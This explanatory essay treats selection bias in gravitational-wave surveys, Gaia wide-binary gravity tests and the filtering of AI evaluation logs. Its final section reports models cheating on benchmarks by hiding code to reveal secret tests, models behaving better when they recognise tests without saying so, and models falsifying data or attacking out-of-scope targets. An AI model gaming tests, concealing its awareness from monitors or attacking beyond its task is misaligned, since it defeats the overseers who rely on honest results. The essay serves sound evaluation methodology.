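Inserted signals can also help set an upper limit on the number of events when a search detects none. If a search would recover 1% of mergers and finds none, there were probably fewer than about 230, since a larger number would have had less than a 10% chance of producing no detections. *Search for Compact Binary Coalescences with Sub-solar Mass Components* (2026) uses inserted signals to set such limits on mergers involving objects lighter than the Sun. The limits depend on the masses and spins that the researchers assume, so the paper estimates the search's sensitivity for several possible populations.

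One shortcut is to fit a curve to the detected events and then divide it by the selection function. *Accounting for selection biases in population analyses* (2024) shows that this can work if the detected events follow a known formula from which the original population can be recovered. But fitting them with the formula for the original population and then dividing gives a biased result, because that formula doesn't describe the detected events. Essick and colleagues reject the shortcut for real searches, where detection depends on noisy data and not directly on the true properties.

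### Using ignorance of the discarded data

All these formulas treat the survivors as real signals. Messenger and Veitch dropped that assumption in their simulated search for neutron-star mergers. They allowed for the possibility that any one-minute trial contained a signal or only noise, whether or not it passed the threshold. A trial that passed with a strength x contributes

p(x|signal) × P(signal) + p(x|noise) × P(noise)

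and a discarded trial contributes

P(x ≤ T|signal) × P(signal) + P(x ≤ T|noise) × P(noise)

The second expression describes exactly what the researcher knows about a discarded trial, which is that it was below the threshold. She doesn't know by how much, or whether it contained a signal. The probability of a signal depends on the merger rate, which Messenger and Veitch estimated together with the average and spread of the neutron stars' masses.

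They repeated the analysis with thresholds from 7 down to 3. At a threshold of 3, 98.8% of the trials that passed were noise, but the estimates were still unbiased and more precise than at any higher threshold. Each reduction helped less than the last, because the result was approaching what they would have got with no threshold. They concluded that researchers should use the lowest threshold their computers can handle.

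The comparison analysis, which treated every trial above the threshold as a merger, overestimated both the average mass and the spread of masses. The simulated noise produced apparent masses spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.8 times the Sun's, while the real neutron stars clustered around 1.2, so the errors grew as a lower threshold let in more noise.

The advantage of a low threshold depends on knowing the noise distribution. In the simulation, Messenger and Veitch knew it exactly and measured the masses without error. They also warn that assuming a wrong merger rate would bias the other estimates. *GWTC-5.0* uses a stricter threshold for studying the population than for listing events. It accepts a candidate only if, in at least one of its searches, noise would produce one at least as strong less than once a year. It estimates that about 10 of the 267 accepted candidates are noise.

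### When correction fails

A correction needs the selection function that produced the data. *GWTC-5.0* leaves out mergers that independent groups found in the same recordings, because its inserted signals test only the collaborations' own searches. It also omits a sufficiently significant candidate from a test period before the observing run, because people's choices might have affected the selection. An incomplete record of the rejected data is just as harmful as the wrong selection function. If the experimenter's notebook lists only half of her discarded readings, the censored likelihood gives a gain of 0.83 grams, six standard errors above the true value.

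*Quick recipes for gravitational-wave selection effects* cites work suggesting that errors in the selection function may already be the main limit on what astronomers can infer from gravitational waves.

The assumed error distribution also has to be right, especially in the tail. Suppose the error of the balance is really 1.1 grams, but the experimenter thinks it is 1. The survivors alone then give a gain of about 0.9 grams, and adding the number discarded (the censored likelihood) gives 0.65. The unfiltered average would still be 0.5. If instead 1% of the readings have errors three times as large as usual, the survivors alone again give about 0.9, because a few very high readings raise their average. The censored likelihood gives 0.53, because those readings barely change the number that pass.

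No correction can recover a group if none of its members survive the filter. Essick and colleagues inserted signals from objects with masses between 1 and 1,000 times the Sun's and nearly circular orbits. If someone uses these signals to study a population that includes lighter objects, the sum for α omits those objects but still gives a plausible number. Essick and colleagues call this a "silent truncation error".

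The same thing can happen on the balance. Suppose the experimenter has another 500 samples, which lose 2 grams each when heated. The chance that even one of them gives a reading above 2 grams is less than 2%, so the surviving readings look the same as before and still give an estimated gain of 0.5 grams. Including the number of discarded readings in the calculation lowers the estimate only to 0.36 grams, because she assumes that all the samples gain the same amount. The true average is a loss of 0.13 grams. If she picked 100 discarded readings at random, about 26 would come from the samples that lost mass.

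## How the filters decide a dispute about gravity and binary stars

Astronomers who test gravity with pairs of stars all use data from the European Space Agency's Gaia satellite, but they reach opposite conclusions. Groups led by Xavier Hernandez and Kyu-Hyun Chae report the faster orbits that MOND predicts, while Pittordis and Sutherland, and later Banik and colleagues, report that Newton's law fits much better. The two sides discard different pairs, and each has written a review that finds serious faults in the other's work. Hernandez, Chae and Aguayo-Ortiz (2023) defend the MOND signal in *A critical review of recent GAIA wide binary gravity tests*, and Cookson and colleagues, who include Banik, Pittordis and Sutherland, reject it.

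### The signal and the error for one pair

If two stars with a total mass M follow a circular orbit at a distance r from each other, Newtonian gravity gives them a relative speed of

√(GM/r)

where G is the gravitational constant. For 1.5 solar masses and 10,000 astronomical units, this is 365 metres per second, and MOND adds about 20%, or 73 metres per second. Gaia's main data show only motion across the sky, and the orbits are usually elongated, so the stars spend most of their time moving slowly. The measured velocity is typically a little over half the circular speed, which reduces the difference between the theories to about 40 metres per second.

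To compare pairs of different mass and separation, astronomers divide the measured velocity by the circular speed:

scaled velocity = v_sky / √(GM/r_sky)

where v_sky and r_sky are the relative velocity and separation across the sky. Under Newton, the median should be about 0.55 at every separation. Under MOND, it should rise to about 0.66 around the MOND radius and then level off, because the Galaxy's own gravity limits the effect.

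Gaia measures a star's motion as an angle. At 200 parsecs (about 650 light years), an error of 0.1 milliarcseconds a year becomes a velocity error of 95 metres per second for one star and 134 for the difference between two. Averaging many pairs would not remove the effect of such errors, because the size of a velocity can't be negative and random errors therefore inflate it on average. The errors matter more in wide pairs, which move slowly. Adding the error to a typical scaled velocity of 0.55, as a root sum of squares, gives about 0.56 at separations of 1,000 astronomical units and 0.66 at 10,000. Newtonian pairs would then show nearly the whole rise that MOND predicts.

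Most real errors are much smaller. The typical error of 35 metres per second raises the value at 10,000 units only from 0.55 to 0.56. But some pairs have errors several times larger, so filtering on precision is reasonable.

### Five filters on velocity

The simplest filter limits the velocity error, and Chae and Yoon recommend a limit of 50 metres per second. The error hardly depends on the separation, and in the sample they tested, this limit removed about 20% of the pairs and slightly lowered the median at every separation. They attribute the lower median to unseen companion stars, which can increase both the velocity and its error.

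A minimum ratio of velocity to error is a filter on the measured signal, and it removes slow pairs. If the error is 50 metres per second and the velocity must be at least twice that, the filter removes pairs with scaled velocities below 0.09 at a separation of 1,000 astronomical units, and below 0.27 at 10,000. The median scaled velocity of the remaining pairs therefore rises with separation. When Chae and Yoon raised the required ratio from 1 to 2, the rise in their data became steeper. They call this a bias, although it favours their own conclusion.

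A limit on the relative error of each star's own motion is less likely to cause bias. One of Chae's samples requires this error to be below 0.5%. Stars drift past the Sun at tens of kilometres per second, much faster than they orbit each other, so the drift largely determines which stars pass. Hernandez and colleagues describe the same limit as applying to the pair's relative velocity, but this must be a mistake, because that would require errors of about 1 metre per second.

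An upper limit on scaled velocity removes most of the unbound stars that are passing each other. A limit as low as 1.5 also removes the fastest bound pairs that MOND predicts, which slightly weakens any real signal.

Banik and colleagues (2024) instead limited the error in the scaled velocity to 0.1, with a looser limit for scaled velocities above 2. This cut made the median slope downward in Chae and Yoon's simulated Newtonian pairs. For a pair with a total mass of 1.5 solar masses, the 0.1 limit allows a velocity error of about 115 metres per second at a separation of 1,000 astronomical units and about 37 at 10,000.

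Because the masses are uncertain, the filter also limits the scaled velocity itself. For pairs of 1.4 solar masses, 10,000 astronomical units apart, with masses uncertain by 6.8%, a velocity error of 32 metres per second lets through scaled velocities up to 1.23. The limit falls to 0.77 at an error of 34 metres per second and 0.34 at 35, and at 36 no pair passes. Chae and Yoon calculate that only 18% of the widest pairs in Banik's data pass this filter.

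### The samples and their results

| Study | Pairs | Separation (thousand units) | Distance limit (parsecs) | Filter on velocity or its error | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez's group, 2024 | 574 | 0.2–12 | 125 | Velocity below about 4 km/s | MOND |
| Chae, 2023 | 26,615 | 0.2–30 | 200 | No limit on scaled velocity or its error | MOND |
| Pittordis and Sutherland, 2023 | 73,159 | 5–20 | 300 | No strict limit on either | Newton |
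| Banik and colleagues, 2024 | 8,611 | 2–30 | 250 | Error in scaled velocity below 0.1 | Newton |
| Cookson and colleagues, 2026 | 1,421 | up to 30 | 130 | Scaled velocity below 2.5, error below 0.1 | Newton |

None of these studies relied on a strict ratio of relative velocity to error. They differ more in how they handle unseen companions. A third star orbiting close to one of the visible two adds mass and makes that star move back and forth, which usually raises the measured velocity. The effect is largest in wide pairs, because the two visible stars orbit each other slowly, so it can be mistaken for MOND.

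Hernandez's group tries to exclude them by discarding stars that look too bright for their colour, stars whose motion Gaia fits poorly, and pairs with any other Gaia star within half a parsec. In the 2024 sample, gravity matched Newton's law at separations below 2,000 astronomical units (1.00 ± 0.1 times the Newtonian strength) and was 1.5 ± 0.2 times as strong at wider separations. Orbital speed grows with the square root of gravity's strength, so the wider pairs would orbit about 22% faster than Newton's law predicts. The limit of 4 kilometres per second did little to exclude passing stars, because at 10,000 astronomical units it corresponds to a scaled velocity of about 11.

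Chae kept the companions in his 2023 sample and estimated their share from close pairs, where the two theories agree. He then found gravity 1.43 ± 0.06 times as strong in wide pairs. A sample about a tenth as large, chosen to contain almost no companions, gave 1.49 ± 0.2.

Pittordis and Sutherland fitted the effects of companions and passing stars at the same time as gravity. Banik and colleagues extended this method by dividing their data into 540 cells by separation and scaled velocity and fitting seven quantities at once. One of these quantities was an index that is 0 for Newtonian gravity and 1 for MOND. They obtained an index of −0.021, with an error of about 0.06, and excluded MOND at 16 standard deviations.

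Cookson and colleagues used strict selection and compared the median scaled velocity in six ranges of separation, without modelling companions. The medians were flat, and the best Newtonian fit was 548 times as likely as the best MOND fit. They calculated the error of each median as the scatter divided by the square root of the number of pairs. For normally distributed data, the error of a median is about 25% larger than that. Using the larger error would reduce the ratio from 548 to about 56, which still favours Newton.

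### Whether the signal disappears at 2.5

A plot by Banik and colleagues is the source of the claim that an apparent MOND signal disappears when the upper limit on scaled velocity falls from 5 to 2.5. Cookson and colleagues argue that a real signal couldn't disappear this way, because no genuine pair should have a scaled velocity above 2.5. This is a good argument against measurements made with a limit of 5. The exact limit matters little in Cookson and colleagues' own sample, where lowering it from 2.5 to 1.5 removes only 13 of the 1,421 pairs and raises the preference for Newton from 548 to 883.

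But Banik's pairs had also passed the filter on the error in scaled velocity. Chae and Yoon tested the two effects separately in three samples, including Banik's. With an upper limit of 2.5 or even 1.5, and an error limit of 50 metres per second, the median still rose with separation. With the upper limit at 1.5, it peaked at 15–20% above the Newtonian prediction. Much of the rise disappeared when they applied Banik's error filter instead, and the median fell with separation when they halved that filter's limit to 0.05.

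The upper limit alone therefore doesn't explain the disagreement. The remaining rise isn't necessarily due to MOND, since many unseen companions produce scaled velocities below 1.5 and no upper limit can remove them.

### Objections to the Newtonian results

Hernandez and colleagues object first to the range of separations. Pittordis and Sutherland started at 5,000 astronomical units and Banik and colleagues at 2,000, so neither team could check its method on close pairs, where the theories agree. Banik's best Newtonian fit needs unseen companions in about 70% of pairs, while direct surveys find fewer than 50%. The orbits in that fit are also more elongated than independent measurements suggest.

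They first assumed a companion share of 65% and analysed 5,635 of Chae's pairs wider than 2,000 astronomical units. Newtonian gravity fitted almost perfectly, and MOND seemed to fail by more than five standard deviations. When they added the closer pairs, the Newtonian model predicted velocities that were too high for them. Lowering the share to about 40% corrected the predictions for the close pairs, and MOND then fitted the wide ones. More companions or stronger gravity can therefore account for the same velocities in a fit, although the result for the wide pairs assumes that companions are equally common at all separations.

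They also object that both Newtonian studies compared noisy data with models without measurement noise. Noise can raise or lower measured velocities, whereas companions mostly raise them. If MOND were true, noise would produce some very slow pairs that a noise-free MOND model could not explain. A Newtonian model would fit them better, and could explain the fast pairs by adding companions. In Pittordis and Sutherland's data, the median error in scaled velocity was 0.14, larger than their 0.1-wide cells. In Banik's data it was about 0.06, with cells 0.08 wide, so errors would often put a pair in the wrong cell.

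To measure the effect, Hernandez and colleagues simulated 9,155 pairs that obey MOND, gave 40% of them companions, and added 50 different sets of errors. They then compared each resulting set with Banik's two best models. The comparison favoured MOND on average, but results within one standard deviation of the mean ranged from 33 standard deviations in favour of MOND to 24 in favour of Newton. Banik's result, about 19 in favour of Newton, was within this range.

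Cookson and colleagues replied with the opposite experiment, making 100,000 copies of Banik's real velocities and scattering each copy by the velocities' errors. Almost all the copies favoured Newton about as strongly as the original data. They point out that an error of 0.1 would broaden a distribution of width 0.5 by only 2%, a tenth of the MOND effect.

Both experiments scatter a similar number of pairs by similar errors, so they should find a similar spread. The spread that Hernandez and colleagues report seems too large. If the errors are independent, a spread that large would require that moving a single pair by its error typically changes the odds between the theories by a factor of nearly 80. Two theories whose predicted speeds differ by 20% shouldn't produce changes that large. One possible cause is their formula, which as printed takes the probabilities from the noisy data and the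 counts from the model, the reverse of the usual method. This could give nearly empty cells too much influence.

The reply doesn't settle whether noise-free models are biased, because it adds noise to the data a second time but still leaves noise out of the models. The argument about the 2% broadening suggests that the bias is small for Banik's measurement errors, but a simulation with noisy models would be a better test.

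The review raises several smaller objections:

- Banik's estimate of gravity hardly changes with the assumed companions or orbit shapes, although the three affect velocity in similar ways.
- The best Newtonian and MOND models differ most for the closest pairs, where they should be most alike.
- Both Newtonian studies rejected a pair only if another star lay within two thirds of its separation, while Hernandez's group required more than eight times the separation.
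- They included stars at greater distances, where companions are harder to see, and Banik's study required a velocity along the line of sight for only one star in each pair.
- Neither study tested its method on simulated data or on a cleaner subset of its pairs.

The 2026 sample addresses some of these objections. It includes close pairs and was selected more strictly, and its analysis doesn't fit a companion share. Cookson and colleagues also argue that a different distribution of companion orbits could reduce Banik's companion share to about 50%.

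### The reply to the 2026 study

Chae and Yoon replied in July 2026. They say the 2026 sample has only 61 pairs in the MOND regime, uses wrong masses for many stars, and was selected with a biased filter on colour and brightness. Scaled velocities typically scatter by about 0.27, which gives the median of 61 pairs an error of about 0.04. MOND predicts a rise of about 0.1, so a sample of this size can count against MOND but can't exclude it decisively. Chae and Yoon report an anomaly of more than three standard deviations in a sample with eight times as many pairs in the MOND regime.

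They also blame Banik's error filter, but their own evidence suggests that it matters less here. They find that pairs within 150 parsecs typically pass it anyway, and Cookson and colleagues say that nearly all the pairs in their sample that pass the other filters also pass this one.

The result is sensitive to other choices, though. When Cookson and colleagues extended the sample from 130 to 150 parsecs, MOND became 12 times as likely as Newtonian gravity. They then excluded pairs in which Gaia had ever detected a double image of either star, which might indicate a companion, and Newtonian gravity became 88 times as likely as MOND. This filter has a good physical reason, and Banik and colleagues had used it before, but it needs testing on simulated pairs because it reverses the conclusion. In another comparison, removing nine pairs from the two widest ranges weakened a slight MOND-like rise.

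Chae and Yoon's most serious charge is that Banik and colleagues' 2024 model set Newtonian velocities too high. For one standard distribution of orbit shapes, Banik and colleagues gave a median scaled velocity of 0.64, while Chae and Yoon say it should be 0.55. Calculating the median directly for randomly oriented orbits also gives 0.55. If the same error affected the whole analysis, gravity in the supposedly Newtonian model was about 37% too strong, close to what MOND predicts. Cookson and colleagues mention that the 2024 median was about 0.6 and theirs about 0.5, but don't explain the difference. Their test avoids the problem because it fits the overall level and checks only for a rise.

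### Reviews by the parties

Cookson and colleagues also scored earlier studies against a checklist of 17 good practices and concluded that MOND signals shrink as methods improve. Many of the items are sensible, such as correcting for the slightly different directions in which we see the two stars. Omitting this correction raised the median in their widest pairs by about 0.15, more than the MOND effect.

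But they wrote the checklist after the results were known, and gave the highest score, 14, to the study by Banik and colleagues. Three studies from 2023 scored 8, and they consider only one of these, which favours Newton, still valid. The critical review is no more neutral, since Hernandez and colleagues examine their own six studies and find no serious fault in the main conclusions. Cookson is unusual in having co-written a 2022 paper with Hernandez that claimed an anomaly.

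### A simulation that could separate the explanations

A useful version of the test with inserted signals would simulate two catalogues of star pairs, one obeying Newton and the other MOND, with the same companions, passing stars and measurement errors. Each group would then apply its complete selection and analysis to both. A rise in the Newtonian catalogue would show that the method can create a false signal, and a flat result from the MOND catalogue would show that it can remove a real one.

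A simple example shows why both catalogues are necessary. It uses pairs of 1.4 solar masses, 10,000 astronomical units apart, with velocity errors of 35 ± 3 metres per second and no companions. Banik's error filter passes about 42% of the Newtonian pairs, lowering their median from 0.55 to about 0.50, and about 38% of the MOND pairs, lowering their median from 0.66 to about 0.57. An astronomer who compared 0.57 with the median of 0.55 for close pairs would see almost no rise and might reject MOND. If she compared it with the filtered Newtonian median of 0.50, she would see an excess of about 14%. Real errors vary more from pair to pair, which weakens the effect.

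Chae made this kind of comparison in 2024 and still found an excess, though a weaker one, after applying Banik's filter. Chae and Yoon simulated Newtonian pairs without companions, and Hernandez and colleagues simulated MOND pairs with companions but tested only the fit. A full simulation would also need to vary the number of companions with separation, because a method that assumes a constant share could mistake this variation for a change in gravity.

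The MOND prediction is also uncertain. A 2025 calculation by Pflamm-Altenburg gives both stars mass, instead of treating one as massless, and finds a smaller effect near the MOND radius. A 2025 study by Pittordis and colleagues found that Newtonian gravity fit the data better than an older approximation of MOND, but Chae and Yoon found that the new prediction fits much of the same data slightly better than Newtonian gravity does. The simulation should therefore include several versions of MOND. An outsider could choose the law of gravity for each simulated catalogue and reveal it only after both sides have submitted their answers.

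## How to filter evaluation logs

Both sides in the dispute over star pairs know roughly how large Gaia's error is for each star, but researchers who filter AI evaluation logs often don't know how large their instrument's error is. Their instrument is whatever they use to decide whether a transcript shows a certain behaviour. It can be a keyword search, a human reader or, increasingly, a second AI model called a judge.

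### The judge as an instrument

A judge that answers yes or no can miss true cases or flag non-cases. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity. For example, a researcher who searches for the word "test" to find models that notice they are being tested will miss every model that writes only "this looks artificial", and she will flag almost everything on programming tasks.

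A judge model's instructions affect both its false positives and its false negatives. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what leads models to unsanctioned behaviour, used GPT-5 to look for awareness of testing in a random subset of transcripts. A model that knew it was in a sandbox did not count as aware if the system prompt had told it so. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), a benchmark on animal welfare, used a smaller judge model that required clear textual evidence and flagged none of 3,120 transcripts. Either the models were almost never aware of the test, or they rarely wrote anything clear enough for the judge to flag.

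The instrument also includes the steps that process the judge's answer. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality check failed none, while human readers confirmed 23 defects. The judge model had detected many such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with the cart or the order confirmation, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. The quality check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

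Human readers make errors too. When two people independently read 80 of these conversations, one listed 15 defects and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect. A researcher who treats one reader's labels as the truth will therefore count some of the judge's correct flags as false positives.

### Choosing test items by failure

Developers often build a test from items a model has failed, because items it always passes are not very informative. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory runs a model four times on each of 1,600 items, and the true pass rate on every item is 50%. The chance of four failures in a row is 1 in 16, so the model fails about 100 items on all four runs. The laboratory then retrains the model and tests it again on these items. Even if the retraining did nothing, the pass rate on them will rise from zero to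 about 50%.

The old model would also pass half the time on a rerun, so its rerun score is the right baseline. Running each item more times before selecting reduces the problem, since only about six of the 1,600 items would fail eight runs in a row.

Rerunning the selected items removes the bias from chance failures, but not the bias from selecting items that one model fails. Suppose two models each have a fixed 10% of items that they always fail, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. On the items the old model fails, it scores 0% and the new model scores 90% on every rerun, even though both score 90% on the full set. To compare them fairly, the laboratory would need to choose items at random, or choose those failed by a third model whose failures are unrelated to either model's.

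OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes several tests of this kind. OpenAI built one set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. It drew another set from conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. To test resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model give harmful help), it used prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models.

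OpenAI warns that the error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary use. It also says that older models are expected to refuse fewer of the jailbreak prompts, because the prompts were designed to defeat such models. But selection also affects the size of the improvement. One measure in the factual test is how often Astra repeats the exact error a user reported. A different model would probably repeat fewer of those errors even if it made just as many of its own.

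Selecting items by expected failure is safer if the expectation doesn't come from the runs being scored. In another test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. It expected that models might turn to this target when their legitimate attempts failed. At the highest reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. Difficulty is a prediction-only filter here, so either result was possible, but the rates apply only to very hard problems.

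### Discarding runs that cheated

Researchers also have to decide what to do with runs in which a model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. Sol's attempts to cheat included hiding code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and extracting source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

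The estimate depends almost entirely on what happens to these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discard | about 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | none given |

Discarding the cheating runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the honest runs on the same task. Suppose a model attempts one long task ten times. It cheats in six runs and works honestly in four, of which three succeed. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the cheating runs are discarded and 90% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats only when it is stuck, the six runs would have failed and 30% is correct. If it takes any shortcut it happens to find, whether or not it could solve the task, 75% is a fair estimate. The success rate without cheating must lie between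 30%, if all six runs would have failed, and 90%, if all six would have succeeded.

Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that determine whether a horizon is 10 hours or 100. For those lengths, the estimate has to rely on a curve fitted to other tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. Fixing a rule before seeing the result is better than choosing among the three numbers afterwards, but METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement in this case. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. All three numbers also depend on detecting the cheating, because undetected cheating that worked counts as an honest success. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would supply the missing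 data. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might also help.

### Removing runs that are aware of the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so researchers sometimes remove runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. In an invented set of 1,000 runs, the model recognises the test in 300. It misbehaves in 2% of those and in 20% of the other 700, for a total of 146 cases, or 14.6%. Removing all 300 runs would give 20%, the rate when the model doesn't recognise the test. If a monitor finds only half of the 300, removing that half leaves 143 cases in 850 runs, or 16.8%.

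If the researcher knows that the monitor finds half of the aware runs, she can correct for those it misses. It found 150, so there are 300 in total. If the aware runs it missed also misbehave 2% of the time, the aware runs contain 6 of the 146 cases. The other 700 runs contain the remaining 140, a rate of 20%.

But she can rarely measure the sensitivity, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose a second model behaves exactly like the first but mentions the test in only a tenth of its aware runs. The filter removes 30 runs and leaves a rate of 15.0%, so the second model looks safer only because it mentions the test less often.

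Real models do differ in this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A filter based on such mentions would remove fewer runs from the model that recognises more tests. A model that identifies a test when asked afterwards may not have recognised it while working. The paper instead uses a model that leaves a marker when it recognises a test, which labels each run even if the reasoning doesn't mention testing. A monitor's sensitivity could be measured on such a model, though it might differ for other models.

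Anthropic warns, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the apparent improvement in voiced awareness of being tested is confounded, because Opus 4.6 can often recognise tests without saying so. In later system cards, Anthropic reports significantly more voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models, and describes Claude Mythos 5's rates of awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

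### How system cards treat these runs

OpenAI checked one of its main results by removing runs in which a model showed awareness of being tested. It had Sol and Astra each continue 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use, with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, or 53% fewer. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model showed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

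This suggests that voiced awareness doesn't explain Astra's better result, but it leaves open how much unvoiced awareness contributes. There are also so few flags that, from chance alone, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to about 69%. OpenAI considers another check more informative, in which it showed a judge the original run and the simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. This measures how realistic the test is without relying on what Astra writes about it. But the judge was Sol, and Astra may detect clues that Sol misses.

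Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored can be treated like contaminated tests, which the model saw in training. It also reports how often runs graded as aligned fall into a narrower category, in which the model seems to act on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. In the ExploitGym test, much of Astra's reasoning in the broader category was about whether the task was intentionally impossible, so removing every run with such reasoning would discard many with no sign that the model had noticed the planted target. OpenAI acknowledges that its judge infers the narrower category by interpreting the model's reasoning, which doesn't establish causation.

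Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because awareness was high and the testing period was short. It found voiced awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one level of reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest. In one task, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo's conclusion seems more defensible than removing the flagged half of the runs and reporting a rate for the rest, since the rest would include an unknown number of runs in which Astra was aware but didn't say so.

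Awareness can also increase misbehaviour. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which it could attack outside software projects. Astra attacked them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, removing the aware runs would lower the measured attack rate. AISI doesn't yet know whether that was why it attacked. In past security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it.

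Aware and unaware runs may also come from different tasks. A crude scenario can make the test obvious and the temptation unusually strong. Removing aware runs then leaves mostly subtler scenarios, so the misbehaviour rate may change even if awareness does not affect behaviour. Comparing aware and unaware runs of the same scenario reduces this problem.

Researchers can avoid filtering the logs by directly changing the model's awareness of being tested and keeping every run. *A Model Organism* cites a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing this awareness made misaligned actions more likely in some cases. Steering changes the numbers inside the network as it runs, so it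 could also affect behaviour other than through awareness.

### From flags to a rate

Researchers also often use a judge to flag transcripts and estimate from them how common a behaviour is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts show sabotage, a true rate of 0.1%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the 100. It also flags about 100 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about half of its flags are false and the share of transcripts it flags is nearly twice the true rate.

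*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for Pinterest, measuring how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. For rare behaviour, the false positive rate matters far more than the sensitivity. Missing 10% of the cases lowers the estimate by a tenth, while a false positive rate of 0.1% doubles it. Since label errors usually push rare rates upwards, Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same items and experts have checked the most influential ones.

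A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the estimate. Let θ be the true rate, r the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The judge flags a share r of the true cases and a share f of everything else, so the share it flags is

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives p − f = (r − f)θ, and therefore

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the sabotage example, p is 0.19%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate of 0.1%.

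Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to judge models and calculate its uncertainty. They estimate r and f from transcripts that humans have also labelled, so the error in the result is roughly

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)

where n is the number of transcripts that only the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-cases and true cases that humans label. Judging more transcripts shrinks only the first term. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 30%, and it flags half of all transcripts, the corrected rate is 33%. With 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval is still about 10 percentage points either way, even with unlimited judged transcripts. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot and then labelling more of whichever kind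 contributes more uncertainty. In this case, that means about three non-cases for each true case.

For rare behaviour, most of the error comes from the second term. Suppose the researcher in the sabotage example estimates f from 1,000 harmless transcripts. She should expect one false positive, but she could easily see none or two. The corrected rate would be 0.21% with none, 0.10% with one and slightly below zero with two. Measuring f to within about 10% takes about 100,000 human-labelled harmless transcripts, as many as there are in the entire log.

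### Using human labels on a random sample

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and false positives. The researcher calculates the judge's flag rate on all transcripts and then subtracts the judge's average overcount on a random sample that humans have labelled:

estimate = flag rate on all transcripts − (flag rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

In a made-up example, the judge flags 20% of 100,000 transcripts. Humans label a random 500 of them and find 80 true cases, while the judge flagged 110. The judge therefore overcounts by 30 in 500, or 6 percentage points, and subtracting this from 20% gives an estimate of 14%. If its errors in the sample were 35 false positives and 5 misses, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. The human labels alone give 16% with a standard error of 1.6 points, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 13.7%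 with a standard error of 1.4 points.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, if the human-labelled transcripts are a random subset. Neither method performs well when the behaviour is rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has a 37% chance of containing no true case. With the judge from the sabotage example, prediction-powered inference has a standard error of 0.105 percentage points, which is larger than the true rate and slightly larger than the standard error from the 1,000 human labels alone.

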